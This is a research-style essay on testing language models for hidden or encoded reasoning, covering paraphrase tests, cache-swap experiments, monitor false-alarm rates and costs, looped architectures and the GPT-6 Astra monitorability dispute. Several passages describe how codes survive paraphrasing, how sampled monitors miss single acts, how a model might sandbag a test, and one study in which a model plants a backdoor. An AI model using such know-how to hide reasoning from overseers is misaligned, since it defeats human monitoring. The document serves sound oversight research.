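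Roger tested whether extra positions alone were enough. He trained one copy to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering and another to answer with no reasoning at all, and both did poorly. So for these models, extra positions could not replace written reasoning on MATH. The result provides little evidence about hidden work that accompanies real reasoning, because a chain of thought, unlike a list of numbers, gives the model intermediate results to build on.

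The length of the paraphrase matters for the same reason. A paraphrase with half as many tokens gives the model fewer positions to work in, so accuracy could fall even if the wording held no code and the paraphrase lost no facts. Roger's limit on changes in length reduces this problem. A researcher who suspects hidden computation can also compare short and long paraphrases with the same content. If the model does better with the longer version, that would be a reason to run a swap or an ablation, which can test the cache entries directly.

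### Whether the paraphrase removes a code

An unchanged score is also little evidence against a hidden code if the code can survive paraphrasing. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) centre their critique on this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They note that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published a test for encoded reasoning, and argue that neither outcome of that test has a clear meaning.

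To test how well paraphrasing works when the answer is known, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries of loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to approve the loan. The applicant's finances alone predicted the right decision about 70 percent of the time, while a hidden attribute of the applicant predicted it perfectly. The model learned to encode that attribute in the summary, and its decisions from the original summaries were 100 percent accurate.

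Anwar and colleagues then reworded 1,000 new summaries for each of six encodings, once with a mild prompt adapted from Roger's and once with an aggressive prompt that told the paraphraser to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message. Some encodings survived even the aggressive rewording. When an encoding survives, both copies in a paraphrase-and-distil test could learn it and score equally well.

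The copies might also fail to learn a code that the original model did use. Ten thousand examples may be too few to teach a base model to write and read it, in which case the copy trained on the original texts would score no better than the copy trained on paraphrases. Researchers can check for this by comparing the copy trained on the original texts with the model that wrote them. If the copy is much weaker, equal scores between the two copies are little evidence about whether the original model used a code.

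Users of the test can reasonably defend a narrower claim, that equal scores show whatever this paraphraser removed was not important for these tasks. This is close to how Anthropic words its first conclusion. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that paraphrasing can fail. They planted the encodings through explicit examples, and encodings that arise during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt. Mathematical reasoning may also leave less freedom than a loan summary. Anwar and colleagues used a Qwen model as the paraphraser, so their results do not measure how well paraphrasing by Claude Sonnet 4 disrupts encodings.

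A positive control would strengthen the reply. Before testing the real model, the researcher trains another copy of it to depend on a known, harmless code and puts that copy's text through the same procedure. If the accuracy gap does not appear, the test cannot detect even that kind of code, and equal scores for the real model deserve little weight. Reporting how much of the wording changed also helps. In the loan experiment, the mild paraphrases kept roughly half to three quarters of the original pairs of adjacent words, while 68 to 84 percent of the pairs in the aggressive paraphrases were new. Repeating the test with paraphrasers from different developers would reduce the risk that the paraphraser shares tendencies with the model under test.

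Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no paraphrase. They give the reasoning text to the model under test, $M$, and to a trusted model, $T$, of similar ability that does not know any code. Both must answer at once, with and without the text. The steganographic gap is

$$\Delta=\big(A_M^{\text{with}}-A_M^{\text{without}}\big)-\big(A_T^{\text{with}}-A_T^{\text{without}}\big),$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Suppose that the text raises $M$ from 30 to 80 percent and $T$ from 30 to 65 percent. The gap is then 15 points, and it measures how much more useful the text is to $M$. For the six planted encodings, the gap was between 27 and 52 points.

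A gap of this kind has other possible causes. The trusted model may be less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted models. $M$ may also do more useful hidden computation than $T$ over the same tokens. Giving both models filler of the same length would show whether $M$ benefits more from extra positions alone, but it would miss hidden computation that builds on the written steps. The measure also requires the auditor to choose a task for which the hidden information is useful, and a model that recognised the test could deliberately underperform.

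### Lower scores without a code

Rewording a text can lower the score even if the text contained no hidden code, when its benefit depends on the type of tokens in it. Baherwani and colleagues found that animal names helped Qwen3-235B count variables far more than Fibonacci numbers did. The words in both lists are unrelated to the problem, but swapping the lists changes the score. A paraphraser might cause a similar change by turning sentences into equations or adding a bulleted list.

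Rewording the same text in several styles can help identify this effect. If the text contains a code, any paraphrase that destroys it should reduce accuracy. A drop in accuracy due to token type should vary with the style, and some paraphrases might give higher accuracy than the original.

A more ordinary cause of a drop in score is that the paraphrase loses meaning. In one of Roger's published examples, the model had to find the cosecant of 330 degrees. It correctly worked out −2 and then paused to double-check, but the paraphraser turned that pause into "This is wrong." In the sample solution from the copy trained on these paraphrases, the model rejects correct values in the same words. Overall scores hardly fell, so performance on the math was evidently robust to some damage of this kind, but on another task the same paraphrasing errors could lower scores and look like the loss of a hidden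 code.

Anwar and colleagues used a model to compare originals with paraphrases, and it rated the meaning as preserved in 97 percent of cases under the mild prompt and 84 percent under the aggressive one. Errors included changing annual expenses to monthly ones and 12 years to a decade and a half. The researchers also paraphrased 2,000 ordinary summaries with no planted code. Under the aggressive prompt, overall accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 percent, but accuracy on loans that should be rejected fell from 67 to 59 percent, because the vaguer wording had removed signs of financial trouble. Accuracy on loans that should be approved rose from 71 to 74 percent.

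A paraphraser can be too weak or too capable. A weak model may drop steps or refuse to paraphrase. Roger found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword long texts at all, and used the larger Sonnet model instead. A more capable model may recognise a hidden message and keep it, which is why Roger and Greenblatt recommend a trusted model too weak to do so. A capable model may also correct mistakes in the reasoning, and the resulting gain in performance could offset the loss from removing a code. Hiding the question from the paraphraser, as Lanham and colleagues did, makes such corrections harder, though a chain of thought often repeats enough of the question for a capable paraphraser to reconstruct it.

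Unfamiliar style is hardest to avoid when the model has to continue from reworded text. In an exploratory run, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, as paragraph-by-paragraph rewording would require. Even without paraphrasing, this lowered accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. The baseline for such a test should therefore keep the same blocks and interruptions but use the original wording. Fine-tuning the model on reasoning in blocks, some of them reworded, would make the format familiar, but it might also teach the model to use a code that survives paraphrasing.

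Even training doesn't remove the problem entirely, because one style may be harder for a base model to learn than another. Style can also distort the comparison with a trusted model. In one of the loan experiments, the trusted model scored 47.8 percent on summaries in a style it had not seen in training, and 65.2 percent when it first rewrote them in its own style.

A researcher can estimate the combined effect of these confounds by rewording text that cannot contain the model's code, such as solutions by people or by an unrelated model. If $A$ is the accuracy of the model when it continues from a text, the part of the drop specific to its own writing is

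$$E_{\text{code}}=\big(A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{own, reworded}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{other, reworded}}\big).$$

Suppose that rewording lowers accuracy from 80 to 74 percent for the model's own reasoning and from 78 to 73 percent for someone else's. Then only 1 of the 6 points lost on the model's own reasoning would be attributed to a hidden code. The control is imperfect because someone else's text is already unfamiliar to the model, so rewording it may do less harm. A second check is to reword the paraphrase again. This can damage the meaning as much as the first rewording did, but it should remove less of any code because less would remain.

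### Crossing wording with cache origin

If a system keeps a summary but drops the reasoning behind it, the next step may be affected by both a code in the summary's wording and information from the reasoning that remains in the summary's cache entries. A crossed comparison tests these separately by varying the wording and the origin of the cache independently.

The model has access to earlier words only through their cache entries, so replacing the original's entries with a paraphrase's makes the model condition on the paraphrase, whatever the transcript displays. The two factors a researcher can vary independently are therefore the wording and the context in view when the model computes the entries. Let $y$ be the original summary, $y'$ the reworded one and $h$ the dropped reasoning. The four arms use $C(y\mid h)$, $C(y\mid\text{nothing})$, $C(y'\mid h)$ and $C(y'\mid\text{nothing})$. All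 four use prefill and hide $h$ from later tokens.

The table gives the pattern to expect from each channel, with invented accuracies.

| Source of the benefit | Original, $h$ in view | Original, no $h$ | Reworded, $h$ in view | Reworded, no $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover state | 74% | 61% | 74% | 61% |
| Coded text | 74% | 74% | 61% | 61% |
| The same information in both | 74% | 74% | 74% | 61% |
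| Hidden computation over the summary | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The third row is the main reason to run all four arms. If the code and the leftover state hold the same information, the model can do without either one. Recomputing the original summary has no effect, and neither does rewording it with $h$ in view. Only the arm that removes both loses 13 points. The interaction captures this:

$$I=\big(A_{y,h}-A_{y,0}\big)-\big(A_{y',h}-A_{y',0}\big),$$

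where the subscript 0 means that $h$ was not in view. In the third row, $I=0-13=-13$ points, while in the other rows it is zero.

A paraphrase that drops a fact can produce the same pattern. Leftover state may still supply the fact when $h$ is in view, so accuracy falls only when both the fact and that state are gone. The researcher should therefore check the paraphrases against the originals. The paraphraser should not see $h$, because it might add facts from it. With a model such as Memento, unfamiliar entries may also lower accuracy in both arms without $h$.

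Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple effect. If each of the two differences has a standard error of 3.1 points, as in the earlier example with 200 questions, and their errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 4.4 points. A 13-point interaction would still be distinguishable from noise, but a 5-point one would not. The reworded summaries should also be about as long as the originals.

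A variant works within a single chain of thought, where nothing has been dropped. The researcher rewords one sentence and keeps the next one word for word. The researcher can take the kept sentence's cache entries from a run with either version of the first sentence, and can separately choose which version later tokens attend to. If rewording the first sentence lowers accuracy but restoring the kept sentence's original entries brings it back, the model must have stored information from the original first sentence in those entries. That information could be a decoded message or a fact that the paraphrase lost. If the two versions differ in length, the researcher has to re-rotate the keys.

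Both versions require control over the cache, which in practice means using an open-weight model or getting the cooperation of the company that runs the model. A customer who can only send text can compare the two wordings without $h$, but cannot have a summary's entries computed with $h$ visible and then hide $h$ from everything that follows. Researchers also can't add the cache comparison to the published paraphrase-and-distil results by reusing the original model's entries, because fine-tuning changed the weights that compute and read them. The fine-tuned copies would need their own crossed test, on a task where the model loses access to some of the text.

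## Using these tests to monitor a model

The published experiments show that a channel exists by averaging over many questions. A monitor has to decide whether to flag a single output, usually without knowing the right answer or what the model might be leaving out. Swapping filler entries in DeepSeek V3 gave good evidence of a channel across 500 pairs, but a monitor that flagged an output only when the answer flipped would have flagged only 13 percent of them.

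### A reference and a threshold

Every cache test compares an output with something else. In arithmetic, a template supplies a second problem of the same length that differs in one number. Real transcripts rarely have such a counterpart. If an agent has read forty files and is about to change the code that processes refunds, no other transcript matches this one token for token except for a single hidden value, and nobody knows in advance which value to vary.

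The monitor can create a donor run by changing one detail of the prompt, such as raising a refund limit from $500 to $700, and prefilling the model's original reasoning after it. The reasoning has the same tokens in both versions, so its cache entries from one version can replace those from the other. This works only if the reasoning never mentions the detail, and it tests one suspicion at a time. Recomputing cache entries after removing some of the context needs no donor run, so it is the easiest test to automate, but it mainly detects state left over from the removed context.

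The threshold has to be above the noise in single outputs, which is much larger than the noise in an average. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, a monitor that flagged every changed first token would raise false alarms on up to 8.8 percent of outputs because of rounding alone. A safer method is to run the control comparison, with the full context available in both arms, on a large set of ordinary outputs and pick a threshold that few of them exceed.

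A real effect isn't necessarily a sign of misconduct. Memento's summaries carry leftover state, although nobody trained the model to hide anything. The operator therefore has to calibrate the threshold on harmless uses of the channel as well as on rounding.

### How often an alarm would be right

If a share $\pi$ of outputs has the problem, and the monitor flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are right is

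$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table uses invented numbers: 100,000 outputs, of which 100 depend on a harmful hidden channel, and a monitor that catches 80 percent of those.

| Invented false-alarm rate | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.08% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

If a monitor raises no alarms on $n$ clean outputs, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. To establish a rate as low as 0.08 percent, the operator would need about 3,750 clean outputs with no alarms, and someone would have to verify that those outputs were clean.

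A more realistic option is to run a second test on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the monitor with the 5 percent false-alarm rate passes its 5,075 alarms to a slower test that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. That leaves 64 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 56 percent are correct. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but two cache tests may well fail on the same transcript, for instance because both react to an unusual format.

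### The cost of one more prefill

Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an output of 10,000 from Qwen3-8B. A forward pass needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so prefilling all 12,000 tokens takes about

2 × 8 billion × 12,000 = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations,

plus about a fifth more for attention. Generating the output took about as many, so the check doubles the arithmetic. It adds little waiting time, because a prefill handles all the tokens in parallel. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 0.6 seconds, whereas decoding 10,000 tokens at 50 per second takes over three minutes.

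The price of monitoring depends on how much cheaper prefill is than decoding. At invented prices of 1 dollar per million prefilled tokens and 5 dollars per million generated tokens, the original output costs 5.2 cents and the extra prefill adds 1.2 cents, or 23 percent. One prefill is enough if the monitor only compares the probabilities the model assigns to its own text with those saved during generation. A control arm requires a second prefill. A test that also generates eight new full-length continuations costs over 40 cents, about eight times as much as the original output.

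Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computation. The entries for those 12,000 tokens take 1.8 gigabytes, so keeping them for a million outputs would take 1.8 petabytes. Saving only the tokens and rebuilding the entries by prefill avoids this, but loses any difference between the rebuilt entries and those computed during decoding.

Checking 1 percent of outputs cuts the bill by a factor of a hundred. If a model misuses a channel in 100 outputs and the test catches 80 percent of the cases it examines, the chance of at least one alarm is

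$$1-(1-0.01\times0.8)^{100}\approx55\%.$$

Random checks like these can reveal repeated behavior but would probably miss a single serious act. Developers do sometimes choose full coverage. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports misalignment monitoring on all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost".

### Access

Outsiders cannot run cache tests through an ordinary interface, which accepts text and returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few candidate tokens. They can't hide a span from later tokens only, load a donor's entries or read entries back. Prefix caching doesn't help, because the server stores and reuses the entries without showing them to the customer. Text-only tests can be blocked too. When one tester sent long mental-arithmetic problems to Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, the interface blocked them under its rules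 against reverse engineering.

A developer could run the tests on an auditor's behalf. The auditor would choose the transcripts, the spans to mask and the donors, and would receive only probabilities, so the weights would stay private. Outside testing of monitorability has a precedent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer had run the requested test on the deployed model, with the same serving settings.

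### Context that disappears while its entries stay

Other systems besides Memento also create leftover state. A sliding window does so whenever the oldest tokens drop out, and an agent framework does so when it trims old tool results without recomputing the cache entries for later tokens. A system that writes a text summary and starts a fresh prefill from it creates no leftover state.

Leftover state can mislead a monitor that reads only the remaining context. The simplest remedy is to give the monitor the complete log, including the removed text, but that log doesn't show which later steps could still draw on the removed text. A second log could show this by recording what was in view when the server computed each cache entry. For a model that works like Memento, the second log might look like this.

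| Entries for | In view when the server computed them | Removed text they may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Problem | None |
| Summary 1 | Problem, block 1 | Block 1 |
| Summary 2 | Problem, summary 1, block 2 | Block 2, and block 1 through summary 1 |
| Block 3, in progress | Problem, summaries 1 and 2 | Blocks 1 and 2 through the summaries |

The software can derive the last column from the second if it traces through every intermediate entry, because information can pass from one summary to the next, as it did in the passcode experiments. For each span, the log only has to record where the span starts and ends, which ranges it could attend to, its position numbers, and whether its entries came from prefill or decoding. These few numbers per span take up negligible space compared with the 147 KB of entries per token.

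Such a log identifies possible leftover state, and a recomputation test can then establish whether the model uses it. An auditor can check the log by prefilling a sample of spans with the context it lists and comparing the results with the kept entries, which should match to within rounding error. This check would have exposed the fault in Penaloza and colleagues' set-up, where the server recomputed some entries that it should have kept.

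Keeping entries makes information available for longer, but in an ordinary transformer it does not remove the limit on opaque serial depth, because a kept entry still influences only higher layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model can add opaque computation with every query if it can read stored activations from the bottom layer upwards, process them further and write them back. The number of layers and tokens then no longer limits the depth.

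### Other detectors

Three other methods aim at related problems, and their published numbers show how far each is from a working alarm.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, score how far an answer bypasses the written reasoning. They replace the hidden vectors at the reasoning tokens with matched ones from a run without reasoning, and measure how far the log probability of a reference answer falls ($\Delta_{\text{cot}}$). As a control, they patch an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens ($\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$). Counting any rise as zero, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

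$$\text{bypass}=1-\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_{\text{cot}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}.$$

If patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 3 nats and the control patch lowers it by 1, the bypass score is 0.5. If both lower it by 3 nats, the score is 1, the same as when neither patch has any effect. A score of 1 can therefore mean that the model didn't use its reasoning or that any patch would have damaged the answer. It also doesn't imply hidden reasoning, because a model can recall a fact without reasoning.

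In a test of eight items on a model with half a billion parameters, four scores were exactly 1 and the lowest was 0.44. The reference answers were very unlikely even before patching, with log probabilities between −12.3 and −24.8. The most likely one had a probability of about 1 in 220,000, so the scores are based on strings that the model would almost never have written. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call their experiments a pilot and report no false-alarm rate for the bypass score.

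*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents the Hidden CoT Detection Score, which compares a model's behaviour under three prompts. One asks for reasoning, one forbids it and one is neutral. The score is positive if the model's behaviour under the neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when asked to reason than when told not to. For Qwen3-4B Instruct, the score was between +1.79 and +2.38 on two datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. For the Thinking version of the model, it was between +0.33 and +0.60. Singh and colleagues warn that the Thinking model's result lacks a clean baseline, because that model wrote about 575 reasoning tokens on average even when told not to reason, compared with about 24 for the Instruct model.

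A tiny p-value shows that the average score over a dataset is above zero, but it does not give the error rate for a single answer, which a monitor needs. Resemblance to the reasoning condition is also indirect evidence of hidden steps, since a model may behave similarly under two prompts for other reasons.

Ivanova, Wong and colleagues look for gaps in the text itself. A smaller model, QwQ-32B, predicts each next sentence of a larger model's reasoning, and a judge decides whether the prediction captures the actual next step. Reasoning that skips steps should be harder to predict. The larger model solved programming problems, in some cases while planting a backdoor, and the researchers then had the passages about the backdoor removed. The method separated these edited texts from honest ones with an area under the curve of 0.925, which is the chance that a randomly chosen edited text looks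 more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A version that needs less compute, based only on how improbable each token is under the smaller model, did little better than chance on this comparison.

Another small model, asked whether the reasoning skipped steps, wrongly flagged 13 percent of the intact texts and detected only 31 percent of those from which the researchers had removed a fifth of the content. If one text in 100 had such gaps, about 2.4 percent of the alarms would be right. The sentence method separated some of the other sets perfectly at the best threshold, but Ivanova and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the data, and they used one kind of programming task. They also made the gaps by cutting finished text, whereas a model that works out a step silently may write text that reads smoothly without it.

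The sentence method has a practical advantage over cache tests because it needs only the text. It could serve as the first stage of a two-stage monitor whose second stage uses the cache. Because the stages use different evidence, their errors should overlap less. Neither stage would reliably catch a code in fluent wording, which paraphrase tests can also miss.

### When later results can return to early layers

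In an ordinary transformer, long reasoning has to pass through written tokens, and all of this monitoring relies on that. Some designs weaken or remove this requirement.

| Design | How late results can reach early layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Only through a written token | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer, separate entries for each loop | Within one token, when the next loop begins | One pass times the number of loops |
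| Looped transformer, entries shared across loops | Also through the cache, from one token to the next | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Reasoning in continuous vectors | The final vector becomes the next input | One pass times the number of reasoning steps |

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times for each token. Normally each loop has its own cache entries, so the third loop of a new token reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes. If a model had entries the size of Qwen3-8B's and ran all its layers ten times, it would need about 1.5 megabytes per token.

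*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which describes a looped model called Huginn, saves memory by giving each token a fixed number of slots, $k$. Loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. With ten loops and five slots, it works like this:

1. Token A runs loops 1 to 5 and fills its five slots.
2. In loop 6, A overwrites the slot that loop 1 had filled. By loop 10, it has overwritten all five.
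3. The next token, B, starts its own loop 1 and reads A's first slot. That slot now holds an entry from A's loop 6.
4. B develops the result through loops 1 to 5, and in loop 6 it stores the outcome in its own first slot.
5. Token C reads that slot in its loop 1, and the cycle continues.

Each token can add five loops to a single chain of computation. After 1,000 tokens, the chain can be about 5,000 loops long, even if no token runs more than ten loops and the text is only a row of dots. Huginn was trained without slot sharing, but its score on the chat benchmark MTBench did not fall when it had only four slots, so a developer could adopt slot sharing to save memory without noticing any difference in quality. The possibility of such a chain doesn't show that a model uses it, but reinforcement learning with shared slots could reward a model for doing so.

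*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* approximates the depth of an ordinary transformer as

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the hidden vector and $S$ the length of the text. For Qwen3-8B, with $d=4096$ and a text of 32,768 tokens, this gives 36 × 80 = 2,880. Ten loops would raise it to 28,800. With slots shared as above, every token could add another 14,400, for more than 14 million after 1,000 tokens. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, according to the same paper. The number needs some judgement, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long chains of very small calculations, which the paper regards as a flaw in its definition.

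Sharing slots also changes what a cache test can detect. In a parallel prefill, all tokens finish loop 1 before any of them starts loop 6, so B's first loop can read only A's first-loop entry. The deep chain forms only when the model processes tokens one after another, as in decoding. Recomputing entries from the same text would therefore be informative here, although it reveals nothing about an ordinary transformer. If the model answers better with decoded entries than with entries from a parallel prefill of the same tokens, by more than the noise floor, it is probably using the path across loops. The objection that the recomputed entries are merely unfamiliar to the model would be weaker than it was for Memento, because the model reads entries from parallel prefill whenever it reads a prompt.

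Whether a design breaks the limit can depend on a judgement about whether people can interpret the states between its steps. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if these states are interpretable, and at roughly 48 times that depth in the worst case if they are not. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* classes the model as deep because continuous vectors pass between the steps alongside the text. It also expresses doubt that tools for interpreting such vectors can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

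### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique, recurrent depth, would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

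Pachocki's statement doesn't specify what he counted. If the figure covers a whole answer, it rules out a chain that grows through the cache. If it covers the computation for one token, it limits the number of loops but still allows shared slots. Even a factor of two could be a large increase, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Astra may be two or three times as deep as those models. Three facts would settle most of the question: the maximum number of loops per token, whether an early loop can read entries from a later one, and whether entries remain in the cache after the text that produced them is removed.

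Nobody disputes OpenAI's report that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, adds that OpenAI uses no other white-box technique as a backup, though it is investing in alternatives. The cause is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, blamed the models' growing intelligence, not their architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the looped design as a rumour. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, his article argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need less scratch work. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calls the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

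A benchmark called LatentMathBench added evidence that autumn. The model gets a long list of assignments to four variables, such as b = b − d, and must give one final value without writing out its reasoning. Astra's accuracy fell to 50% at about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as many as GPT-4's. Astra could guess some results without carrying out every step, so the benchmark's creator added harder-to-guess versions based on swaps and on addition, subtraction and bitwise operations. All models scored lower on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

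These results show an unusual ability to calculate without writing, but they are weak evidence about architecture. Some of the tasks don't need long serial chains. For example, a model can combine 64 swaps in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in six rounds. More importantly, nearly all the work happens while the model reads the prompt. If OpenAI's servers prefill prompts in parallel, sharing slots across loops would add no depth during that stage, so it could not explain the score. A better test of slot sharing would compare Astra's score when it writes a long row of filler before answering with its score when the prompt supplies the same filler.

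In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chain of thought contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asked other developers to publish the same relationship for their own models. It still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.
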